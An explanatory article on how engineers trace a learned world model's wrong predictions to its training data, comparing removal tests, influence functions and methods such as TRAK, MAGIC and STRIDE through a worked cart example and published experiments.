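# Tracing Flawed Predictions in Learned World Models to Their Training Data

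## What it means to trace a wrong prediction to training data

A learned world model is a computer model, usually a neural network, that predicts how an environment will develop, for example the next frames of a video, tomorrow's weather, or where a cup ends up after a robot's gripper pushes it. It learns regularities from recorded examples, often from many different places, rather than from physics programmed by its makers. When it predicts wrongly, engineers want to know which examples caused the error so they can repair the model and decide what data to collect or discard next. Researchers call this work data attribution, which means estimating how much particular training data changed a model's output.

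Two models from the autumn of 2026 illustrate the current state of the art. Genie 4, which Google DeepMind announced on 27 October, generates a scene that a user can steer by typing and keeps it consistent for up to two minutes, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. PAN 2, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, takes an opening scene and a written action and returns a video of what may follow. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) reports the university's explanation that world models predict what will happen in the next step, whereas language models predict the next word.

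### States, actions and rollouts

A state is a description of the environment at one moment. For a cart on a track, it might be the cart's position and speed. An action is something an agent does to the environment, such as a push. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a prediction of the next state:

predicted next state = f(state, action; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Surveys differ on whether the action is essential. *World Models* (2026) lists responding to specific actions among the distinguishing features of a world model, while *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) treats candidate actions as an optional input. Even this looser definition concerns an agent acting in its environment. Weather models predict a system their users can't control, so they count as world models only in a broader sense, which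 covers any learned model that predicts how an environment's state will change.

A camera or a thermometer rarely captures the full state of the environment, so most world models build an internal state from past observations to stand in for it. A wrong prediction can start in any part of such a model. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, divides the typical model into an encoder that compresses each observation, a memory that accumulates the past, a dynamics component that predicts the next internal state, and a decoder that turns internal states back into observations.

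To predict more than one step ahead, a program feeds the model's prediction back in as the next input and repeats, which produces a rollout. Oh reserves "trajectory" for a sequence that happened in the real environment and "rollout" for one that a model generated. The difference matters for attribution because developers train models on trajectories, but the errors that worry them often appear in rollouts, many steps away from anything in the recorded data.

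### Why the weights hold no record of their sources

A world model is trained on recorded trajectories, which pair each state and action with the state that followed. The model predicts the next state, and a formula called the loss expresses the prediction's error as a single number, such as the squared difference between the predicted and recorded states. The training program then computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. It repeats this across the whole dataset, usually in small batches of examples, and often makes several passes.

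Suppose for simplicity that each step uses one example. Write θ₀ for the starting weights, η for the size of a step, and g₁, g₂ and so on for the gradients at successive steps. After K steps the weights are

θ = θ₀ − η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)

The saved model contains the sum of its training updates, but not the individual updates. Even a complete record of them would not show what effect each example had, because each gradient depends on the weights at that step, and so on every earlier example. For instance, a robot clip would have changed the weights differently if a thousand driving clips had not come before it.

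In large models this mixing is deliberate. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a family of world models whose engineers convert the motions of cars, cameras, robots and human hands into a common format. Each kind of body has its own small input and output matrices, which retain a little information about the kind of body the data came from, but not the dataset. Everything passes through one shared backbone between those layers.

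Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Data Attribution* that generative models sometimes memorise individual training examples. But a memorised clip doesn't include a record of the archive it came from, so developers have to keep its provenance, the recorded origin of a training example, in their own files, outside the model's weights. They also can't simply subtract a dataset from a trained model. Deng and colleagues describe retraining from scratch as the most principled way to remove the influence of particular examples exactly, but say it is usually too expensive.

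### A cart and two logs

The question of cause can still have an answer. For example, a model might have a single weight, the distance a cart moves per unit of push, which it learns by averaging its readings. Log A holds three readings of 2.0, the true value. Log B holds one reading of 3.0 from a miscalibrated sensor. The average is 2.25, so for a push of 4 the model predicts that the cart will move 9.0, but it actually moves 8.

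| Training data | Learned distance per unit of push | Prediction for a push of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Logs A and B | 2.25 | 9.0 |
| Log A only (B removed) | 2.00 | 8.0 |
| Both logs, one A reading removed | 2.33 | 9.33 |
| Log B only (A removed) | 3.00 | 12.0 |

The prediction of 9.0 is in neither log, so a search for a record that the model copied would find nothing. A model trained on log A alone would predict 8, and one trained on log B alone would predict 12. The error still has a clear cause, because it disappears when log B is removed and grows when a correct reading is removed.

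For an average, we can calculate the effect of removing a reading without retraining. Dropping a reading x from n readings with mean m shifts the mean by (m − x)/(n − 1), which is −0.25 for the reading in B and about +0.08 for each reading in A. Deep networks have no exact formula of this kind, only approximations.

### Three senses of "responsible"

Someone who calls a dataset responsible for a wrong prediction may mean that the data caused it, so the output would have been different without them. They may instead mean that the data are at fault because they contain an error, or that a person is accountable because they should have caught the problem. All three are true in the cart example, since Log B changed the output, its reading is false, and whoever merged the logs without checking the sensor is probably accountable for the mistake.

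The correct readings in log A are also causes of the prediction, since removing one moves it from 9.0 to 9.33. In a large network, removing almost any training example would change almost every output, so a useful causal claim needs to include the direction and size of the effect, such as how much a given error would shrink without particular data.

Now suppose that the sensor behind log B worked correctly and that the cart was on ice, where it really does travel 3.0 per unit of push. Every record in B is then true, but B can still cause the wrong prediction. If the logs do not include the surface, the merged model is wrong on a dry floor by exactly as much as before, and removing B still fixes the error.

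Faulty data can also be harmless. If two bad readings, 3.0 and 1.0, are averaged with the three good ones, their errors cancel and the average is 2.0, which is correct. Deleting both bad readings changes nothing. An engineer who found and deleted only the 3.0 would introduce an error by lowering the estimate to 1.75.

Accountability is even more loosely tied to the data. If a sensor slips just after passing inspection, its false reading may cause a wrong prediction without anyone being to blame. A team that never tried the cart on ice may have to answer for a bad forecast there, even if every record in its logs is true and there is nothing to delete. Experiments on training data directly address only the causal sense. Establishing fault requires comparing the records with the world, and establishing accountability requires finding out who knew what and whose job it was to check.

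### How data mislead a model, and what else can

False records give a wrong value for what happened, as log B does. Correct records mislead the model when they come from conditions different from those in which it is used and nothing in them shows the difference. When records are missing, the model has to extrapolate to situations or actions that have few or no examples in the training data. A defect shared by the whole dataset, such as measurements all taken with one tape measure that reads ten per cent long, affects every record in the same way, so no record stands out from the rest.

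Missing records are easy to overlook because even an enormous dataset can have gaps. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety failures, observes that a dataset may contain many views of a scene but few outcomes for a particular action in it. Coverage, meaning how densely the data sample the situations and actions a model has to predict, therefore depends on which actions were recorded in which states. The survey also describes a timing problem that makes true and false records harder to distinguish. When several sensors are out of sync, each measurement can be plausible by itself while together they describe a moment that never occurred.

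A model trained on good data can still make wrong predictions for many other reasons. One is that its architecture may be unable to represent the truth. If the cart hits a stop after 7 units, a model that only multiplies push by a constant will overshoot for strong pushes, however good its readings. In a real example, Ha and Schmidhuber's early world model encodes each image without reference to earlier ones. According to Oh, this limits its ability to handle situations where part of the state is out of view.

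The training objective can also contribute to a wrong prediction, as it did in the cart example. The model learned the average of the four readings because the average minimises squared error. If it had been trained to minimise absolute error instead, it would have learned the median, 2.0, and correctly predicted 8 even with log B in the data. The mistake therefore required both the bad reading and the squared-error loss. Saying that the data caused it assumes that the rest of the training recipe is held fixed, an assumption that people who make such claims seldom state.

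Error can also accumulate over a rollout. With the learned value of 2.25, ten successive pushes of 1 put the cart at 22.5 instead of 20, so an error of 0.25 per step grows to 2.5. This growth is mild because the cart responds the same way wherever it stands. In most environments, a slightly wrong state leads to a next state that is wrong in a different way, and the rollout may drift out of distribution, beyond the range of situations in the training data. Restarting the model from the true history is one way to distinguish accumulated error from new error. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) includes a test that compares a model's error over a rollout with the error of a single prediction made from the true history.

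Finally, the fault may lie with the planner, the program that uses the model's predictions to choose actions. Wang and colleagues warn that planners tend to favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) shows that different combinations of planner error and model error can explain the same record of an agent's behaviour.

Wang and colleagues assign a failure to the earliest stage at which something safety-relevant went wrong, and treat the later stages as places the error passed through. If an action is missing from the data, the model mispredicts its result, and the planner then chooses it, the failure counts as a data failure. This rule stops people from counting one mistake three times. But it is a classification convention, and it tends to assign failures to the data because the data come first. In the cart example, it assigns the failure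 to log B, even though a different loss would have fixed the prediction just as well. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge in their survey that some failures have no uniquely identifiable cause.

### Removal tests

The direct way to check a causal claim is to carry out what it describes. In a removal test, researchers retrain the model without certain data, keep the rest of the recipe the same, and compare the new output with the original one. For a training set D, a group of examples G and an output f, the effect of removal is

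effect(G) = f(model trained on D without G) − f(model trained on D)

The output must be a number, such as the predicted distance or the loss on one test case. When G is a single example, this is the leave-one-out test. When G is a whole log, archive or simulator, the result is a group attribution. Log B has an effect of −1.0 on the predicted distance, and one reading from log A has an effect of +0.33.

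The effect of removing a group of examples can't be found by adding up the effects of removing each one alone. Removing any one of the three readings in log A raises the prediction by 0.33, for a total of 1.0, but removing all three together raises it by 3.0, from 9.0 to 12.0. When only one is removed, the two correct readings that remain keep the prediction near 9.0. Deng and colleagues point out that many popular attribution methods have no theoretical justification for summing the scores of single examples, although people who use them to select data routinely do so. Measuring the effect of a source therefore requires testing the source as a whole. Even then, removing one source may change little if another supplies the same material.

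Removing a group of examples also shrinks the dataset. A model that has lost a third of its data may get worse for that reason alone, so a careful experimenter also trains a model without an equally large group chosen at random, for comparison. Removal cannot reveal some data causes. If every reading of the cart came from the long tape measure, the model would learn 2.2 even with any of those readings deleted. To test whether missing records caused an error, researchers add the absent data and retrain.

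With these limits, retraining is the standard against which researchers judge every method that takes less compute. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) describe the aim of attribution methods as approximating the causal effect of training data on the trained model's behaviour. Researchers usually grade such a method by retraining on many different subsets of the data and checking how well the method's predictions match the results.

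### Why removal tests are rarely affordable

A full set of leave-one-out tests takes one training run per example, so a dataset of a million clips would need a million runs. Even one run is a large undertaking for a current world model. *Cosmos 3* reports training speeds measured on clusters of 1,024 and 2,048 graphics processors.

One run per removal is also not enough, because the starting weights and the order of the examples vary from run to run, so two models trained on identical data give somewhat different outputs. Vary and colleagues compared this noise with the effect of changing the data. For a small image classifier, the variance between runs on the same subset was 3.43 times the variance from switching subsets. For two language models, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39. On the image classifier, it would take an average over about 35 runs per subset to reduce the noise to a tenth of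 the variance between subsets. One of their collections of retrained models covers 300 subsets with 40 runs each, or 12,000 training runs. The statistical correction they propose cuts the retraining needed for a standard evaluation by a factor of two to five, but the method is still confined to small models.

Tracing a prediction to a single example is harder still, because the effect of one example is so small. Deng and colleagues report that a model trained without one example is often indistinguishable from the original, even after averaging over several runs. Their more basic objection is that the leave-one-out definition assumes training has one best solution, but large networks have many, so it is unclear which two models to compare.

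Measuring the effect of removing single training examples takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on more efficient attribution methods, trained a small language model on 1,024 sequences, removed 50 of them one at a time, and repeated everything with 50 random seeds. For each seed, the model trained on all the data and the models trained with one sequence removed shared their starting weights and data order, which cancelled some of the noise in the comparison. Testing about 5 per cent of this tiny dataset took 2,550 training runs, and testing all of it the same way would take 51,250. *RL-IF* (2026) needed 256 retraining runs to estimate the effects of single deletions in FrozenLake, a toy grid world. The agent there collects its own training data, so a deletion can change how it acts and therefore which data it gathers next. The experiment let those later data change as well.

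Testing whole sources is more manageable. A model with ten sources needs ten removals, each repeated a few times, and the effects are large enough to stand out from the noise. Developers can reduce the computation further by running the test on a smaller model. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten different choices of training data to see whether the small ones responded to the choice in the same way as the largest, which had 760 million weights. Models trained with 175 times less computation responded much as the largest did on most of the test sets, in some cases even where their answers were no better than guesses. With 370 times less computation, the agreement became poor on two of the six test sets, both for question answering.

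That is encouraging for anyone who wants to test a data source with limited compute. But Khaddaj and colleagues measured language models, and separately image classifiers, on single predictions. Small differences between models can grow over a rollout, so a small world model may be a worse guide to a large one than these figures suggest. The other way to save compute is to skip the retraining and calculate an influence score, which uses the trained model's gradients to estimate how the output would change if a training example had more or less weight.

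## How the influence of training data is estimated, and how accurate the estimates are

An influence score estimates how much a model's output would change if one training example's weight were reduced to zero. The calculation takes the rate at which the output changes with that weight and assumes the rate stays constant all the way to zero. Statisticians developed this method decades ago to find observations with an unusually large effect on a fitted model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning, and many later methods approximate or correct that paper's formula.

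### Deriving the influence function

Suppose training has found the weights θ̂ that make the average loss over n examples as small as possible. Write R(θ) for that average and L(z, θ) for the loss on a single example z. Now give z a little extra weight, ε, so that training minimises

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At the old optimum the gradient of R is zero, because otherwise a further step would have lowered the loss. The extra term shifts the optimum by some small amount Δ. At the new optimum the total gradient must again be zero:

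∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient. For a small shift, the gradient of R at the new point is about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves in each direction. In the second term, ε and Δ are both small, so the derivation ignores their product and uses the example's gradient at the old weights. That leaves HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and therefore

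Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

An output f, such as a predicted distance, changes by its own gradient times Δ. Dividing by ε gives the influence function:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ̂) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Removing z takes away its share of the average, which is 1/n, so the estimated effect of removal is this influence times −1/n.

The last factor, the gradient of the example's loss, measures how sensitive that loss is to small changes in the trained weights. Under squared error, an example that the model predicts perfectly has a gradient of zero and therefore an influence score of zero, while an example with a large error has a large gradient.

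The inverse Hessian converts a training example's gradient into a change in the weights. Where the loss curves steeply, moving the weights quickly raises the loss on the other examples, so the same gradient moves them less. Koh and Liang showed the effect of leaving out the inverse Hessian in a simple model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a particular 7, but the full formula showed that many of those images made the model worse at recognising it.

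The first factor, the gradient of the output f, measures how much the prediction changes when the weights change. For a world model, f could be the error at the tenth step of a rollout, provided the program can differentiate through all ten steps.

### The estimate for the cart

The cart model has a single weight, w. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for a reading x is w − x and the Hessian is 1. At the learned value of 2.25, the gradient for log B's reading of 3.0 is −0.75, so the reading's influence on w is +0.75. Multiplying this by −1/4 gives an estimate of −0.1875 for the effect on w of removing the reading. The true effect is −0.25. For a push of 4, the predicted distance would fall by an estimated 0.75, but the true drop would be 1.0.

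| Data removed | Estimated change in w | True change in w |
|---|---|---|
| Log B | −0.1875 | −0.25 |
| One reading from log A | +0.0625 | +0.083 |
| All of log A | +0.1875 | +0.75 |

The estimate falls short because the derivation ignored the small product εΔ. For log B, the exact equation is (1 + ε)Δ = 0.75ε, whereas the influence function uses Δ = 0.75ε. Removing the log sets ε to −1/4, so 1 + ε is 3/4. Only three readings remain, but the influence function still uses the curvature of all four. Dividing its estimate of −0.1875 by 3/4 gives the true change, −0.25. With 1,000 readings, the estimate for removing one would be off by only 0.1 per cent.

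The error is much larger for groups of readings. Log A makes up three-quarters of the data, and adding up the scores of its readings gives only a quarter of the true effect. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) adds a term for groups to the first-order formula. For log B, the next term in the expansion would bring the estimate to −0.234.

Summing also ignores overlap between examples, so it over-counts near-duplicates, as Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*. This matters for world models because their training data often include long runs of almost identical video frames. Tailor and colleagues instead score a whole subset by how much more uncertain the prediction becomes when that subset is removed.

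### Why neural networks are harder

The derivation requires the weights to be at the minimum of a loss that curves upwards in every direction, a condition called strict convexity. The cart example meets these requirements. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) stresses that neural networks generally don't. Engineers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions, in which case the formula no longer describes a shift from one minimum to another.

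For a model with a million weights, the Hessian has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by using a standard technique that computes the product of the Hessian and a vector directly. For each output, they solve once for the inverse Hessian times the output's gradient, then compare the result with each training example's gradient. The solve requires the most computation, but each output needs only one, however many training examples there are.

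"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" compares the estimates with the results of retraining on a dataset of 55,000 handwritten digits. The first test used logistic regression, which has a convex loss. For a test image that the model misclassified, the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence were removed one at a time, and the model was retrained after each removal. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. A second test used a small neural network and the top 100 images, but training continued from the finished weights instead of starting again. This keeps the new network close to the old one, where a local estimate is most likely to work.

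### Measuring accuracy

*RL-IF* removes records in groups of 4,096 when it tests influence scores on simulated walking robots, because noise between training runs hides the effect of a single record.

The usual test is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, often half the full size, train a model on each and record its output for a chosen test case. Separately, they add up the influence scores of the examples in each subset. The score for that test case is

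LDS = Spearman correlation (summed influence scores, outputs of the retrained models)

A Spearman correlation compares the rank order of two lists. An LDS of 1 means the influence scores rank the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means the scores don't help predict that order. Researchers then average the LDS over many test cases.

The target is the average output of models trained on each subset, but experimenters can afford only a few runs to estimate it. Vary and colleagues show how much this lowers the result. If λ is the ratio of the variance between runs to the variance between subsets, and R is the number of runs per subset, then

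measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

For the small image classifier, where λ is 3.43, even a perfect attribution method would show a correlation of about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. (These figures are for ordinary correlation, which is close to rank correlation in this case.) A low LDS can therefore come from a bad method or a noisy test.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare for the same reason. EK-FAC, a widely used method, applies the influence-function formula with an approximate Hessian that takes little compute to invert. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for data attribution, reports an LDS of 0.257 for EK-FAC on GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Vary and colleagues got 0.464 for the same method on a very similar task, after averaging the scores over ten models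 and the outputs over five runs per subset.

LDS also misses some errors. It ignores scale, so estimates that were all a quarter too small, like the single-reading estimates for the cart, would still get a perfect score. It also tests only sums of individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of data, in which the output is 1 only if training includes at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. All four groups matter equally, so they should get equal scores. Groups 1 and 2 then have the same total score as groups 1 and 3, although training on the first pair gives an output of 0 and training on the second gives an output of 1.

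When a model is too large to retrain, researchers can use the tail-patch score to check an attribution method. They train the finished model a little further on the examples that the method ranks highest and see whether it gets better at the test case. *LoRIF* found that this score closely tracked LDS across attribution methods, except for one that ranks examples by how similar the model's internal representations of them are to its representation of the test case. The score shows only whether more training on the top-ranked examples helps, not how much of an error would disappear without them.

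### Comparing gradients: TracIn and TRAK

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) sorts attribution methods by how they avoid the full calculation. Some approximate the Hessian, as EK-FAC does, while others compress the gradients, follow the training run step by step, or retrain on random subsets.

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, is among the simplest. It takes several checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, and at each one compares the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of the training example's loss:

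score = sum over checkpoints of η (∇L(test) · ∇L(example))

Here η is the step size. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step on the example also lowers the test loss, so the example counts as helpful. TracIn needs one gradient per example at each checkpoint but no Hessian. It doesn't require training to have reached a minimum, but it doesn't account for how later training changes the effect of earlier steps.

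In the cart example, suppose w starts at 0 and the test case is a correct reading of 2.0. At the start of training, the test gradient is −2 and log B's gradient is −3, so their product is +6. Log B's faulty reading counts as very helpful because it pushes the weight up towards the right value. At the end of training, the test gradient is 0.25 and log B's is −0.75, so the product is negative and the reading counts as harmful. If the estimate uses checkpoints from the whole run, the early positive products can outweigh the later negative ones and make the reading count as helpful overall, even though the early push has no lasting effect on the finished model.

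TRAK (Park et al., 2023) keeps the correction for curvature but makes the problem smaller. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou et al., 2026) divides the method into three steps. TRAK first approximates the network by a linear model around its trained weights. It then multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, which compresses each gradient to far fewer numbers while roughly preserving comparisons between them. Finally, it applies a leave-one-out formula. The full version of that formula includes the step missing from the cart estimate, which in that example was division by 3/4. TRAK needs a gradient for every example from each of several trained models, but it can store the compressed gradients and reuse them for new questions.

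Tong and colleagues proved that the linear approximation alone can introduce an error as large as the influence. TRAK can therefore rank examples in the wrong order, but it still separates examples with a large influence from those with a small one, as long as the compression isn't too severe.

A simulated classification task, using a model with 200 weights, illustrates this. Influences were large for test cases identical to a training example and small for unrelated test cases. If the ratio of the 5th percentile of the large influences to the 95th percentile of the small ones is below 1, the two groups overlap. With exact retraining, the ratio was 1.66, so the groups were clearly separate. Compression shrinks the large influences faster than the small ones, and TRAK's ratio fell from 1.42 when it compressed the gradients to 150 numbers to 1.11 with 100, 0.89 with 50 and 0.42 with 20.

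These results support using TRAK to shortlist suspect data, but not to estimate how much each item contributed. For a large model, even the shortlist needs checking. In their GPT-2 experiments, Vary and colleagues compressed gradients of 124 million numbers to 2,048, a far greater reduction than any in the simulation. The main theorems cover only models with fewer weights than training examples, so they don't show whether the separation holds for a model like GPT-2. Wrong predictions also rarely involve exact copies of training examples, and Tong and colleagues found that the separation shrinks as the test case and the training example become less alike.

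### Following the training run: SOURCE and MAGIC

Another family of methods traces an example's effect through the steps that followed it, which researchers call unrolling the training run. If plain gradient descent skips example z at step t of a run with T steps, the test loss changes by approximately

η ∇L(test, θ_T) · (I − ηH_{T−1}) … (I − ηH_{t+1}) ∇L(z, θ_t)

where I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. On the right is the push that z would have given the weights. Each bracket describes how one later step passes on or dampens that push, and the gradient on the left converts what remains into a change in the test loss. For the cart, with η at 0.5, every bracket equals 0.5. After ten more steps only a thousandth of the push is left, so log B's early help almost vanishes, as it should.

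SOURCE, by Bae and colleagues (2024), saves computation by dividing the training run into a few segments and treating gradients and curvature as constant within each. It needs several checkpoints from the run, but not one from every step.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, investigated where trajectory-based methods go wrong. They measured true effects by replaying training with one example left out of one update. The largest fixable mismatch between the formulas and actual training was the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers train most modern models with AdamW, which rescales each weight's step according to past gradients. They derived a version of the formula for AdamW. At the lowest learning rate tested on each model, it raised the rank correlation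 with the true effects from 0.480 to 0.842 on GPT-2 and from 0.330 to 0.665 on a language model with a billion weights.

Most of the remaining error came from treating each training step as linear. This error grew with the learning rate and the number of steps left to run. On a small image classifier, the corrected method scored 0.791 at the lowest learning rate and 0.090 at the highest. Influence scores are therefore more reliable for data used late in a fine-tuning run with a low learning rate than for data used early in a long run. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that estimates the size of the error without retraining, and its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the measured errors. They tested classifiers and language models, and leave open whether the same patterns hold for diffusion models, the type behind many video generators.

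Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the exact derivative of the model's output with respect to each training example's weight, instead of approximating it. Their program trains the model with every random choice fixed, then works backwards from the final output. At each training step, it calculates how the output depends on the weight of each example in that batch and on the state of the model just before the step. It then adds up each example's contributions across all the steps to get the derivative for that example.

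Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of the training data and retraining with the same random choices. When they removed 1 per cent of an image classifier's data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, while the best older method had 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the older methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the TRAK and EK-FAC estimates to plot them on the same graph.

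MAGIC's accuracy fell as the share of data removed rose to 20 per cent. Even an exact derivative gives only a linear approximation of the effect of a large change. For the cart model, trained until it settles, MAGIC would still estimate log B's effect as −0.1875. Testing random removals also provides little evidence of how accurate the estimates are when one coherent source is removed, which may change the model much more than removing a random sample of the same size.

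Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to score words and word fragments in the training data by how much they helped a fine-tuned language model answer biosecurity questions. When they filtered out the top-scoring 10 per cent and retrained, the model's loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they filtered out a random 10 per cent. This confirms that the scores identified influential data, but not that they predicted the size of the effect.

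Quirke and colleagues also compared four methods on the GPT-2 task, using 400 retrained models and 50 test cases. One of the methods, TrackStar, is an influence-function method that compresses gradients to handle very large datasets.

| Method | What it uses from training | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Final weights, full gradients | 0.257 |
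| TrackStar | Final weights, compressed gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC is accurate, but it needs a separate backward pass for each output, and each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one question about a small image classifier, MAGIC took 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But MAGIC's running time grows with each additional question, while theirs stays roughly constant.

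MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which doubling a small change to an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training recipes don't meet this condition. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and estimate the influence only of data used after that, but this leaves the earliest data out of the investigation.

### The particular model and the average model

Suppose engineers train the same world model ten times on the same data with different random seeds, and three of the ten wrongly predict that a pushed cup will fall off a table. The engineers could ask how removing a dataset would change the average prediction over many such runs, or how it would have changed the prediction of one of the three models that were wrong.

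Most attribution methods address the average. Ilyas and Engstrom explain the limit of this approach by splitting the expected squared error of an attribution estimate into two parts:

expected squared error = (estimate − average output)² + variance of the output between runs

A better method can reduce the first part. The second part comes from chance differences in training, so the data alone cannot explain it. Fixing the starting weights, the order of the examples and every other random choice makes the second part zero. The difference between two runs then comes only from the change in the data, which allows MAGIC to be nearly exact.

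A team that wants to know why a deployed model failed needs to estimate the data's influence on that particular model, but a team deciding what data to buy for its next model needs the average influence over many training runs, since the next run will have different random choices. Averaging accurate single-model results over many seeds gives the average effect, but the effect on a particular model cannot be recovered from the average.

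Part of the gap between 0.96 and 0.25 comes from this distinction, because MAGIC predicted the behaviour of the same run it had differentiated, while the older methods are meant to predict average behaviour across runs. However, the older methods also score far below 1 on tests of average behaviour.

A method that starts from one trained model may give unstable estimates of an example's average influence over training runs. *f-INE* (2025) measured how much the influence scores of the same examples varied over three training runs with different seeds. A developer who has only one run can't measure this variation. The paper's method, which builds training randomness into the definition of influence, had 64 per cent less relative variation than LESS, a popular gradient-based method.

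Single-model attribution also needs records that many developers don't have. Someone who downloads a finished model usually gets only the final weights, so they can apply unrolling only to the fine-tuning they do themselves. The original developers need the data order, the random seeds and enough saved states to repeat the run.

### Learning from many subsets: datamodels and STRIDE

A datamodel estimates influence from the results of retraining instead of from gradients. Researchers train many models on random subsets and record which examples each one saw and what it predicted. They then fit a simple formula, usually a sum:

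predicted output = sum of the scores of the examples included in training

The method needs no Hessian and doesn't require training to reach a minimum. It assumes, as LDS does, that the effects of training data add up. It can require thousands of training runs, but the same retrained models can be used to analyze many outputs, so most of the computation happens before the first analysis.

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep the regression without the retraining. It leaves the original model unchanged and learns a small adjustment to the model's internal activations for each of many overlapping subsets of the training data. Each adjustment is meant to imitate the effect of training on its subset. For a new test case, the program applies the adjustments one by one and records how much each changes the loss.

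The program then has to recover scores for millions of examples from far fewer measurements. This is possible only if a few examples account for most of the effect. The largest experiment had about 11.4 million training examples and 1,000 subsets. If only 50 examples mattered, the theory suggests that roughly 600 measurements would be enough, up to a constant factor. The program searches for the scores that best fit the measurements while keeping most scores at zero.

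Dagli and colleagues tested STRIDE on four language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion weights, using models trained on 256 subsets of the data to check its estimates. STRIDE had an LDS of 0.158 to 0.179 and took about ten hours on one graphics processor for the largest model. The next best method, AirRep, scored 0.141 to 0.159 on the three smaller models and would have needed an estimated 116 hours on the largest. In tests on fine-tuned models, STRIDE scored 0.16 to 0.40 and TracIn 0.09 to 0.15, but AirRep did better than STRIDE on two of the four datasets.

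The speed is useful, but scores below 0.2 are too low to support a claim that a particular example caused a particular error. Noise in the retrained models may partly explain the low scores. The causal argument also has a gap, because STRIDE learns its adjustments without using any retrained model. It rewards an adjustment for improving predictions on the examples in its subset and leaving unrelated predictions alone, which may differ from what retraining would do. The method also depends on sparsity, and no small set of examples accounts for an error that comes from a fault spread across a whole archive.

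### Using small models as stand-ins

Another way to save computation is to calculate influence scores on a small model and apply them to a large one. Khaddaj and colleagues tested this with image classifiers. They calculated TRAK scores on networks of different sizes, then checked how well each set of scores predicted the outputs of the largest network when it was retrained on random subsets of the training data.

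On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, scores from the largest network had an LDS of 0.21, and scores from networks 1,000 times smaller had an LDS of 0.19. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, accuracy fell sharply only when the small network was more than 1,000 times smaller than the large one. The images scored as most helpful and most harmful also overlapped considerably across network sizes.

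The small networks' scores were thus almost as accurate as the large network's, but even the large network's scores, at 0.21, only weakly predicted its behaviour. Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that a better attribution method might depend more on model size. Their results justify using a small model to choose which sources to test by removal, but they don't show that a small model can explain an error that only the large model makes.

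## Simulated balls: a video model that copies its nearest training example

Tracing an error by retraining requires a model small enough to train many times and a full list of its training data. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, got both by using a simple physics simulator. They generated between 30,000 and 3 million short clips of coloured balls on a plain background and trained video diffusion models on them from scratch. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a video remains. Each model received the first three frames of a clip, enough to work out the ball's speed, and generated the other 29.

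The researchers trained only one component, a compressor, on ordinary images and videos, and then kept it fixed. It probably didn't cause the errors below, because passing true clips through it barely changed the speeds measured in them.

Each clip shows a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling along a curve. Training speeds ran from 1 to 4 units per second. The test clips included balls moving within this range, slower and faster balls, and balls of unfamiliar sizes. The error is the average difference between the speed in the generated clip and the true speed.

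For constant motion, a model with 310 million weights, trained on 3 million clips, had an error of 0.012 inside the training range. Measuring true clips the same way gives an error of 0.010, so this is nearly perfect. Outside the range, the same model's error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably help. A smaller model's error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. Larger models did no better. The extra clips all came from the same range of speeds and sizes, so the experiment shows only that sampling a range more densely doesn't teach the model what happens beyond it.

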